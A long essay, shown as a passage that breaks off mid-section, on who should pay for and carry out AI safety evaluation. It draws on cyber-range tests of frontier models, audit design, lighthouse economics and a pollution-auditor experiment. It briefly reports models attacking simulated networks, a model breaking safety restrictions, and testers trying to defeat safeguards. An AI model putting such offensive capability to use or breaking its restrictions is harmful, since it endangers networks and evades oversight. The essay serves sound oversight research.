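# Public versus private provision of AI safety evaluation and testing

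## What AI safety evaluation is and who can provide it

AI safety evaluation means finding out what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether the company that built it keeps the resulting risks under control. Most of it is hands-on testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation methods including simulated attacks on the model, standard sets of test problems, and risk assessments for particular fields.

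Developers, the companies that build and release models, do much of this testing themselves. Non-profits such as METR, commercial firms such as Irregular, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre also do it. Governments must now choose whether to do the testing themselves, pay someone else to do it, supervise the people who do it, or leave it alone, as they have before with boilers, grain and new drugs. The choice is hard to discuss in the abstract because "testing" covers several jobs and "private" covers several ways of organising them.

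### One test from start to finish

Cyber capability is a good example because the outcome is fairly clear (the model breaks in or it doesn't) and UK AISI has published its procedure in some detail. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's tests of a model that its developer, Anthropic, announced in April 2026.

An evaluator first decides which threat to test for. The developer OpenAI sets a threshold called Critical in its safety rules. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), a model can reach it by independently finding unknown vulnerabilities and developing exploits (working attack code) against well-defended real systems. UK AISI's test addressed a narrower threat, in which someone who has already got into a company's network sets a model loose inside it.

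In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a piece of text (the flag) in a vulnerable system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack involves dozens of connected steps, so UK AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

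Evaluation tasks also become less useful over time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company then built a new internal version because of concerns about contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the test material in training and a perfect score may partly reflect memorization.

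The evaluator, whether public or private, then needs the model itself. Anthropic gave UK AISI a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, for its test.

Drawing out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, is the step that a newcomer is most likely to overlook. Models work in tokens, the small chunks of text that they read and write, and a model with a larger token budget can try more things, notice its mistakes and start again. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. The researchers, all at UK AISI, took seven sets of difficult tasks and up to 12 models, and raised the budgets to between ten and a thousand times the usual level on the five sets outside cybersecurity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-knowledge questions, published evaluations typically stop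 at 64,000 tokens; here the limit was 5 million. They also let models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long to hold, and submit answers repeatedly, in some runs with word of whether each answer was right. (In a cyber test that kind of feedback is realistic enough. An intruder usually knows whether he got in.)

Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several of the seven sets, including the cyber tasks, and newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets. A fixed small budget therefore understates the best models' abilities by more as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their techniques simple and treat the results as a lower bound. An evaluator could make a model look safe just by stopping early, and large budgets cost money, so the result depends partly on who pays.

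Scoring is simpler. A capture-the-flag task counts as solved when the model produces the flag, and The Last Ones gives credit for each of its 32 steps. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level flag tasks. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These results apply only to the version tested. UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the improvement could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

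Finally, an evaluator has to report what the scores mean without claiming more than the tests support. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute would not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones, because its ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also cautioned that the first checkpoint's failure to complete Cooling Tower revealed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections.

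Two reports on the same model can leave ministers with quite different ideas of the danger, depending on which one they read. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) said that the model met the Critical threshold. The firm Irregular also tested Astra and found, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. These findings need not conflict, because writing an exploit for a hardened system is different from completing an attack, and "hardened" has no single agreed meaning.

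### Other things an evaluator can examine

UK AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, so the exercise was a capability test, which measures what a model can do when someone wants it done. A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do of its own accord, such as whether it breaks rules to finish a job. Campus Technology reports one such finding by OpenAI, that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. A model can have more dangerous capabilities than its predecessor and still behave better, as Astra apparently did by OpenAI's own account.

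Safeguard tests examine the barriers meant to stop people from misusing a capable model, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI's work on that OpenAI model included both safeguard assessments and capability tests. Capability testers want refusals out of the way, because a model that refuses to carry out an attack may still be able to do it. Safeguard testers instead need every barrier in place so that they can try to get past it.

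An audit has a wider object, the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term for outside experts who verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against standards, with access to confidential information. Their auditor would look at how the company guards its models against theft, how it uses models that it has never released, and who inside it makes safety decisions. Tests of a released model can miss all of this, because harm can come from a model that never leaves the building. (Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test models and might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea. The point about unreleased models holds regardless.)

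### What access lets an evaluator conclude

With the shallowest access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the answers, much as a customer does. With deeper access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's internals, meaning the numbers and intermediate calculations that produce an answer. Access can also extend beyond the model to the training process, the company's records of its own tests and decisions, and interviews with its staff.

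Testers can prove that a model has a capability by querying it, for example by getting it to break into a network. Queries provide much weaker evidence that a capability is absent, since a model may fail because the tester prompted it badly, gave it too few tokens or ran into a refusal. Examining the model's internals can help narrow down these explanations. Testers cannot use queries to establish facts about the company, such as whether managers overruled a safety team.

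Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they describe as the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

For now, developers mostly decide how much access outside evaluators get. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite reports of developers limiting what evaluators could see and giving them very little time. They want evaluation reports to state what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess, so that a company gains nothing by withholding evidence. They also point out that developers hold only part of the evidence. The organisations that deploy a model hold the logs,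 complaints and accident records from daily use, if anyone collects them.

Public evaluators can face these limits too. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state's Auditor General asked the unemployment insurance agency for data about its automated system. The agency depended on an outside developer to fulfil such requests and failed to supply credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits.

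### Four questions inside "public or private"

The confusion between provision and production is older than AI. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) separated the two in discussing American city regions, where reformers wanted to merge many overlapping local governments into larger ones. As *Polycentricity* (Ostrom, 1972) restated the distinction, provision is about how people finance and use a service, and production is about combining inputs to make it. A community can therefore provide a service by contracting with another government or a private vendor, as when a town hires a firm to sweep its streets.

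Provision of AI evaluation should be split into who orders an evaluation and who pays for it, because these may be different parties. For example, a legislature can require an evaluation and bill the developer.

The production question is who carries out the evaluation, and even this work can be divided among several parties. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international exercise on AI agents, and its researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any model itself. They also looked at twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and was chosen from well-documented projects, but the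 distinction between designing a test and controlling the resources behind it is useful for any government that plans to do its own testing on someone else's computers.

The last question is who checks the evaluator. Ostrom noted that people struggle to measure the output of a public enterprise, and so to judge the producer they have commissioned. This is a serious problem in AI evaluation, because a clean report looks much the same whether the model is harmless or the tester was lazy. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

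Different answers to the four questions produce five arrangements:

- **Voluntary private testing.** The developer decides whether a private evaluator tests its model, and no public authority vouches for the evaluator.
- **Supervised private testing.** Private evaluators do the work under public rules, licences and checks, usually at the tested company's expense.
- **Public contracting.** A government specifies the test, pays a private organisation to run it, and checks the work as any customer would.
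- **Industry-funded public testing.** Public employees do the work, and the tested industry pays through fees or a levy.
- **A government laboratory.** Public employees do the work and taxpayers fund it. Here, as with industry-funded testing, the checks come from ministers, legislatures and courts.

| Arrangement | Example | Who pays | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary private testing | Outside evaluations that AI developers commission | The developer | A private evaluator |
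| Supervised private testing | "Skilled person" reviews of UK financial firms, which the regulator can require | The firm under review | An independent expert |
| Public contracting | Passenger screening by private companies at some US airports | The federal government | A contractor |
| Industry-funded public testing | Review of new drugs by the US Food and Drug Administration | Drug makers in part, through fees | Agency staff |
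| Government laboratory | UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | Taxpayers | Institute staff |

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. Taxes still fund part of US drug review, for example, and a government laboratory that depends on developers to provide their models can decide that a test should be run but cannot ensure that it is.

### A test that the state orders and the developer buys

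In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that fits neither the public nor the private category. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, each large frontier developer, meaning a big company at the leading edge of AI, must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The requirement starts in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, another law firm's summary, written before the governor signed the bill, reports that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and that the fee may not depend on the result.

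The state orders the audit, the developer pays for it, and a private auditor carries it out. Kalkar and colleagues find that the law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent but names no authority to designate them. This arrangement is closest to supervised private testing, though with little supervision.

The Illinois audit fits neither the "private" nor the "public" category well. Developers cannot decline it, as they can decline voluntary private tests. But the auditor wants the developer to hire it again next year, whereas UK AISI's staff do not depend on being rehired by the developer. A rule that the fee may not depend on the result does not remove that incentive. If Illinois collected the same money from the developer and assigned the auditor itself, the developer would still pay and a private firm would still do the work, but the auditor would no longer depend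 on the company it examines for its next job.

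## Whether evaluation is a public good

Illinois sends the bill for an audit to the developer. One case for sending it to taxpayers instead is that safety evaluation is a public good: one person can use it without leaving less for others, and people who have not paid can use it too. The argument runs like this:

1. Safety findings benefit many people who do not pay for them.
2. Private buyers therefore pay for too little evaluation.
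3. So government should pay for evaluation.
4. So government should do the evaluation.

A government that should pay for AI safety testing need not do the testing itself, since it can fund a cyber test and have a firm run it. The case for a government laboratory needs a further premise, such as that no contract can specify good testing well enough to enforce it. *The Failure of Market Failure* (Zerbe and McCurdy, 1999) describes the same inference in policy analysis generally. Economists introduced the idea of market failure to explain why public spending might be needed, and analysts gradually came to use it to decide exactly how government should intervene.

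The earlier steps are stronger, but they hold for only some of the things that evaluators produce, and "too little" needs a definition.

### How much testing is enough

The economist Paul Samuelson supplied one in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), a mathematical version of a theory that he traced to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. Take everyone who benefits from a public good and ask what each would give up for a little more of it. Society has the right amount when those valuations, added together, equal the cost of supplying that little more:

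v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = c

Here v is one user's marginal valuation, n is the number of users and c is the marginal cost. Only the eater benefits from a loaf of bread, so everyone else's valuation is zero and the sum has a single term. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, points out that this is the ordinary market outcome, in which a buyer keeps buying until another loaf is worth no more than it costs.

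Suppose a test of one model's hacking ability costs $3 million. The published result would be worth $1 million each to a bank, a hospital group, an insurer, a power company and a city government, all of which want to know how well to defend their networks. None of them will buy the test alone, because each would lose $2 million. Together they value it at $5 million, so it is worth running. If they split the cost, each would pay $600,000 and come out $400,000 ahead. But if the bank stays out and the other four pay $750,000 each, the bank gets the full $1 million benefit without paying. This is free-riding, and if all five try it, nobody runs the test.

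The same arithmetic shows when to stop testing. Suppose a second test also costs $3 million and is worth $700,000 to each party, while a third is worth $500,000 to each. The second is worth $3.5 million in total and the third only $2.5 million, so the right number of tests is two. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, notes that the rule assumes that taxes do not distort people's choices. If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy $1.30 (an invented figure), each $3 million test costs the economy $3.9 million, and the government should stop after one.

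Private buyers may still pay for some testing. Suppose the developer would gain $4 million from the first test, because it would rather find a problem before its customers do, and $1 million from the second. It buys the first test, and if it publishes the result, everyone else can read it for free. It does not buy the second, even though the developer and the other five together value it at $4.5 million. So the existence of private evaluators doesn't refute the public-good argument. A critic would have to show that private evaluators do roughly as much testing as all the beneficiaries together would pay for, which is much harder to establish.

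### What an evaluator has to sell

One round of testing can yield several products, some much easier to sell than others, so "evaluation" is too broad a category to classify as a public good or not.

| Product | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the evaluator exclude people who do not pay? | Likely private buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | No | No | Few, beyond donors and developers with their own reasons |
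| General test method | No | Only while it stays secret | Few, once it is public |
| Particular set of test tasks | Yes, if the tasks leak into training data | Yes, while they stay secret | Developers and other evaluators |
| Confidential report | No, but only the client sees it | Yes | The developer |
| Certificate | It covers only the model or company named on it | Yes | The developer, to help sales |

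A published finding fits the definition of a public good almost perfectly. Many banks can read UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview without preventing others from reading it, and none of them has to pay. A general method is similar once published. Any evaluator can now give models larger token budgets, regardless of who paid for the original experiments.

Test tasks don't fit neatly into the definition of a public good, because careless use by one developer can contaminate them for everyone. An evaluator therefore has a good scientific reason to keep its tasks secret. Secrecy also lets it charge for them, but prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are any good.

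A market can sell confidential reports because the evaluator can withhold them from anyone who hasn't paid, but it may sell too few. If the developer repairs a flaw that the report describes, people who never saw the report are safer too. Suppose a confidential test costs $3 million and is worth $2 million to the developer. The developer won't buy it, even if the resulting repairs would spare outsiders $4 million of harm. Economists call the outsiders' gain an externality, and it can justify public money or a legal requirement to test even when the report itself is a private good.

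Certificates are the easiest product to sell, because the developer can earn back the fee from customers who want reassurance. But the developer needs only a certificate that customers believe, which may take less testing than finding out whether the model is safe.

### The lighthouse as a test of the argument

Economists long used the lighthouse as their standard example of a public good. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build one from self-interest without a compulsory levy, because ships at sea could not be made to pay. Samuelson joked in his textbook about a man "odd enough to try to make his fortune running a lighthouse business". In *The Lighthouse in Economics*, Coase (1974) examined how Britain had run its lighthouses and found that several people had made fortunes from running them.

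Trinity House, a seamen's guild with a royal charter and legal authority over seamarks, was the natural body to build English lighthouses, but it was reluctant to spend its own money. In 1614 about three hundred shipmasters, owners and fishermen petitioned for lights at Winterton, on the Norfolk coast, and Trinity House seems to have done nothing. Between 1610 and 1675 it built no lighthouses, while private individuals built at least ten.

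The private builders solved the problem of payment by collecting tolls in port. A builder first gathered signatures from shipowners and shippers who said they would benefit from a lighthouse and were willing to pay for it. The Crown then granted him a patent, a legal right to build the lighthouse and charge a set toll. When a ship reached port, an agent worked out from its route which lighthouses it had passed and charged for each according to the ship's size. The agents were often customs officers and might collect for several lighthouses.

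Some of the builders took real risks. Henry Winstanley finished a lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks, 14 miles off Plymouth, in 1699. He had spent £8,000 and taken in £4,000 when a storm in 1703 swept away the lighthouse and killed him. Two other men then built a replacement for profit. By Coase's count, private individuals had originally built 34 of the 46 lighthouses standing in England and Wales in 1820, and Trinity House had built 11.

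Samuelson's second objection would hold even if tolls were easy to collect. Letting one more ship use a light costs nothing, so a toll that keeps any ship away is a pure loss. The same objection applies to an evaluator that sells its findings by subscription, because a small hospital that cannot afford the fee goes without, and excluding it saves nobody anything. Coase accepted the logic but doubted that it mattered much for ships. By his rough estimate, light dues in 1971–72 came to £8.9 million, well under 1% of the annual cost of running ships that traded with Britain, which was about £1,400 million. A fee for safety findings might take a much larger share of a small organisation's budget.

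### Why Parliament bought the lighthouses

In 1836 an Act of Parliament gave Trinity House all the English lighthouses and empowered it to buy out the remaining private owners. Parliament's main complaint was that the lights cost too much, although the public-good argument would lead one to expect a complaint that there were too few.

The Crown had fixed many of the lighthouse tolls when there was little traffic, and as trade grew the same rates produced enormous profits. Taylor (2001), in *Private Property, Public Interest, and the Role of the State*, finds that reformers talked mostly about money and little about safety at sea. Joseph Hume, the radical MP who led the campaign, called the private system "jobbing and plunder". The state had helped to create the problem, since in the 1820s the Treasury renewed the expired leases of several private lights, against the advice of a parliamentary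 committee, and took a share of the profits for the Crown.

After a committee reported in 1822, Parliament allowed Trinity House to make offers to the owners but did not oblige them to sell. The leaseholders of the Smalls light asked a price that Trinity House considered extortionate, and one of those at Longships would not negotiate, according to Taylor. Parliament therefore made sale compulsory in 1836.

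The owners were well paid. Coase puts the total compensation at just under £1.2 million, including £1.07 million for four lighthouses: Skerries (£445,000), Spurn (£330,000), Smalls (£170,000) and Tynemouth (£125,000). Trinity House completed the purchases by 1842. It had borrowed against future tolls to pay for them, so the shipowners who were supposed to benefit saw no reduction in tolls until after it had repaid the loans in 1848.

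*Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision* (Dunn, Bogart and colleagues, 2021) compared the lights working in 1831 and found no clear difference in maintenance costs between private owners and Trinity House, after allowing for location and type of light. Trinity House's tolls, however, were about 58% lower on a like-for-like comparison, an estimate based on only 27 lights. It also paid its collectors a lower commission at the same ports. A parliamentary committee had counted 682 collectors for 11 private lighthouses and 102 for Trinity House's 39 lights.

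Trinity House's own tolls had not always been low. It cut them after the 1822 committee criticised them, and Dunn and colleagues suspect that it did so to look like the right body to take over the private lighthouses. The evidence therefore supports consolidating toll collection and controlling toll levels much more than it supports the claim that private owners could not keep a lighthouse lit.

After the takeover, ships went on paying tolls, and when Coase wrote in 1974, Britain had never financed its lighthouses out of general taxation. Coase describes Trinity House as a private organisation with public duties. Hume had wanted a new public board, but the committee outvoted him.

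### How private the private lights were

Coase concluded that private enterprise could provide a lighthouse service, with the government's role limited to establishing and enforcing property rights. His critics think this leaves out most of what the government did.

Van Zandt (1993), in *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, argues that there is no clear line between private and government provision. A government may, for example, set a schedule of charges and punish departures from it, which makes a service worth supplying even though the supplier remains private. Van Zandt calls this a mixed system. Bertrand (2006), in *The Coasean Analysis of Lighthouse Financing*, directly challenges Coase's conclusion. In passages quoted in *The lightship in economics* (Candela and Geloso 2018), she notes that the Crown imposed the tolls on shipowners and could enforce them with fines or prison. She infers that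 collection worked only because payment was compulsory.

Coase and his critics disagree about what kind of right a patent gave. A captain owed the toll whether or not he wanted the light, and could avoid it only by sailing elsewhere, whereas a baker can use the courts to collect only from customers who took bread. The toll therefore looks a lot like a tax whose proceeds the Crown had assigned to a private builder. If so, the English lighthouses are poor evidence that a market can supply a public good unaided, but good evidence that private producers can supply one when the state makes people pay. Coase and his critics hardly differ on that second point, and it is enough to reject the inference that if government should pay, it should also do the work.

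Candela and Geloso give a lightship as an example of a service funded without compulsion. In 1731 David Avery and Robert Hamblin moored a vessel with lanterns on its mast at the Nore, a sandbank in the Thames estuary. Their patent covered the invention but gave them no right to collect tolls. They took subscriptions from merchants and sailors in advance, and charged ships from sixpence to one shilling and sixpence a voyage, depending on tonnage. Candela and Geloso estimate running costs of £298 to £345 a year and potential revenue of £675, both in 1832 prices. Trinity House, which claimed the sole right to charge for such services, opposed the venture, and Avery eventually negotiated to run the ship on its behalf.

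This is the best evidence for voluntary payment, but it is weak. The revenue is an estimate of what the ship could have earned, and the venture ran independently for perhaps two years, too short a time to learn whether merchants would have kept paying once the novelty wore off. Captains could pay at the Customs House, so even this venture had some connection to the state. The location was also unusually favourable, because most ships passing the Nore were going to or from London, where a collector could find them. In a later paper, *Coase and transaction costs reconsidered*, Candela and Geloso argue that Trinity House's interference at the Nore paved the way for nationalisation. The interference may have kept out cheaper competitors, but it came a century before the Act of 1836, which the toll-holders' profits explain more directly.

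Block and Barnett (2009) accept Bertrand's conclusion against Coase but still hold that private lighthouses without state support were possible.

Technology can also change how public a good is. Mirrors in the 1780s and Fresnel lenses in the 1820s each made lighthouses more than ten times brighter, according to an essay by the historian Theresa Levitt that Conversable Economist's *An Update Concerning the Economics of Lighthouses* (2020) quotes. Ships could now reliably see lighthouses from a safe distance along the open coast, and the purpose and financing of lighthouses changed. A dim light at a harbour mouth mainly helps ships about to enter the harbour, where somebody can charge them, while a bright one also helps ships bound for somewhere else. In 1831 harbour authorities ran 38 lights and paid for them, along with docks and piers, out of harbour fees. Dunn and colleagues estimate that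 these lights cost 44% less to maintain than comparable ones. The Act of 1836 did not affect them.

### Collecting payment for AI evaluation

Lighthouse tolls worked because most of the ships that used a light later docked where an agent could collect payment. The obvious equivalent for AI is a model's release in a country's market. A government can demand a fee or an audit at that point without having to identify everyone who might benefit from a safety finding.

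Shipowners who paid lighthouse tolls also wanted good lighthouses, since their own ships might hit the rocks. Coase thought this was a strength of the toll system. A committee of shipowners, insurers and shippers reviewed the lighthouse budget, and its members had reason to support a new light only when it was worth the money. Developers who pay for evaluation would watch the cost just as closely, but they would have less reason to insist on thoroughness, because much of the harm that a poor test misses falls on other people. A fee on developers therefore deals with free-riding but does not settle who will insist on thorough evaluation.

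Voluntary payment could cover some of the gap. Candela and Geloso cite a proposal by the economist Earl Brubaker (1975), under which a producer takes payment in advance and refuses to start without it. In the example of the $3 million test, an evaluator could ask the five parties for $600,000 each and cancel unless all five pay. The bank then cannot refuse to pay and still get the result. The scheme works with five parties if they believe the evaluator will cancel. With five million beneficiaries, no one person's payment decides whether the test runs, so everyone again hopes that the others will pay.

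Donors could also fund evaluation. Donations support METR, for example. Hermits and religious orders ran some early lighthouses without profit, and The Unbroken Window quotes Van Zandt on a chapel at Ilfracombe, in Devon, that served as one. In Samuelson's terms, a donor who cares about everyone's safety counts everyone's valuation as well as his own, so he may fund the $3 million test alone. But donors can also free-ride on each other. Two foundations that both want a test may each wait for the other to fund it, and if a government starts paying, either may decide that its money would do more good elsewhere. A donor who also wants to have contributed personally is less likely to hold back.

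Governments can free-ride too. Coase asked who was supposed to pay when foreign ships used British lights without calling at a British port. The same question arises on a larger scale with published findings about a model used worldwide. British taxpayers fund UK AISI, but people in every other country can read its reports. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will stop testing too early, for the same reason that the bank and the hospital group did. National funding therefore reduces the shortfall but won't close it unless governments share the cost or divide the work.

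Finally, a government may want to test models for reasons unrelated to free-riding. In 1955 Samuelson retreated from "the pure theory" of public expenditure to "a theory", because public spending and regulation also rest on other considerations, as the later chapter *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure: Partial Equilibrium* recounts. Testing whether a model can help with nuclear weapons may require secrets that a government will not share with a contractor, and officials who have never run a test may be poor judges of one they buy. Such reasons could support a government laboratory even if private buyers already paid for plenty of evaluation.

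## Whether an evaluator can be independent of the company that pays

Charging developers for evaluation spares taxpayers the cost, but it may give developers leverage over their evaluators. How much leverage depends on what else the developers control, because payment is only one of several ways to influence findings.

### What independence consists of

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one. If it pays the evaluator directly, it can negotiate the fee or withhold part of it until it has read the report. It may exclude an awkward subject from the scope of the work, such as a model that it uses only internally. It may also give the evaluator too little access to find much, or insist on approving whatever the evaluator publishes, and it can hire a different evaluator the next year. Kalkar and colleagues find that frontier developers now hold most of these powers over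 the evaluation of their own models.

Different parties can hold the powers to pay an evaluator, choose it, and control its access to what it evaluates. In a British "skilled person" review, the firm pays, but the financial regulator can appoint the reviewer. UK AISI doesn't need developers' money but still needs access to their models. Anyone who calls an evaluator independent should be able to say which of these powers the company lacks.

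Evaluators can also have ties to a company outside the evaluation contract. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, since those services can be worth more than the audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice about the problems they find. They also cite research on how far evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and opinions about AI risk. Rules about payment will do little about this, because people who agree about which risks matter may overlook the same things even when no money is involved.

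### When an honest report pays

Suppose an examiner has found a serious fault and can either report it or write a clean report. If it cares only about money, it will report the fault when

q × P > r × V + h

The left side is the expected penalty for a false report, where q is the chance that someone exposes it and P is the examiner's resulting loss from fines, a lost licence and lost clients. The right side is the expected loss of business from a true report. V is the future profit from this client, r is the extra chance of losing the client after an unfavourable report, and h is the part of the present fee that the client can withhold.

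In an example with invented figures, an evaluator expects $2 million in future profit from a developer. An unfavorable report raises the chance of losing that developer by 30 percentage points, which costs $600,000 on average, and lets the developer hold back $300,000 of the fee. An honest unfavorable report therefore costs the evaluator $900,000 on average. A falsely favorable report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost $4 million, so the expected penalty is only $200,000.

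If a public body assigns evaluators at random, the developer can't take next year's business elsewhere, so r falls to zero. If the evaluator gets a fixed fee from a common pool, the developer can't withhold any of it, so h falls to zero. Re-checks instead raise the expected penalty for a false report. If a second examiner repeats a random 20% of the tests and always recognises a false report, q rises to 20% and the expected penalty to $800,000.

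| Arrangement | Cost of a true report | Expected penalty for a false one | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $900,000 | $200,000 | Lying |
| Re-checks only | $900,000 | $800,000 | Lying |
| Pooled payment only | $600,000 | $200,000 | Lying |
| Random assignment only | $300,000 | $200,000 | Lying |
| Random assignment and pooled payment | $0 | $200,000 | Honesty, unless the developer offers a bribe |
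| All three, with a $500,000 bribe on offer | $500,000 | $800,000 | Honesty |

With these numbers, no single reform is enough. Closer checking, the usual remedy, fails as long as the developer can punish the evaluator by taking its business elsewhere.

The inequality leaves out conscience, which keeps some examiners honest even when honesty loses them money. It also leaves out the cost of the work. An examiner whose fee doesn't cover a proper test may skip the test and so never find a fault to conceal.

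### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has tried all three reforms together. Since 1996 its High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year. The auditor's report goes to the plant and to the state pollution board.

The board, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the scheme had respectable formal safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could also strike off an auditor for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* puts the average cost of a proper one at 40,000,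 so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

| Part of independence | Old system | New system |
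|---|---|---|
| Choice of examiner | The plant chose | Researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Future business | The plant could rehire or replace the auditor | Researchers made a new random assignment each year |
| Scope | State rules fixed the contents of the report | No change |
| Access | Auditors visited on dates arranged in advance | No change |
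| Who received the report | The plant and the board | No change |

Engineering colleges also re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings under the new system, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

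The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that had stayed in the old system, to check how honest its audits were. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

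The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported particle levels just under the limit at 39% of plants, while re-checks found such levels at 14%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new scheme cannot explain the result. The auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed. This counts against a view that Duflo and colleagues take from the psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors, who doubted that an auditor deeply involved in a client's interests could be impartial at all.

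About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Water pollution accounted for most of the drop. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also influence the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

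The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so less than 10% of the time when plants were less than 50% over the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them, and an AI evaluation is less useful if no authority will act on it.

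Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each reform contributed, because they introduced the reforms together and had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect, although nobody had randomised its timing. They doubt that higher pay alone would have helped, since an unchecked auditor could have just kept the money. They warn that over a longer period the re-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

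For AI, the unchanged rows of the table are as important as the changed ones. State rules already determined what a Gujarati auditor measured and who received the results, whereas developers often decide both for AI evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random would do little good if the developer could still limit them to a week of testing through a chat window.

Re-checking would also be harder. Two teams measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but a model's scores vary with its token budget. A fair re-check would need the same version of the model, the same tasks and the same budget, and it could show only that the first team had reported its results truthfully, not that the test was any good. Yearly reassignment could also waste a lot of effort, since an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where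 an auditor has to learn a client's books.

### Car inspections and competition

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditor and who paid at the same time. Vehicle inspection helps separate the effects of the two, because drivers nearly always pay for the inspection but cannot always choose the inspector.

In the United States, private garages do much of the vehicle emissions testing. Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites for *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* and found that 27 states license several competing firms, 11 run their own stations and one licenses a private monopoly. A garage that passes a car with high emissions pleases the driver, who may come back for repairs, but exposes other people to the exhaust.

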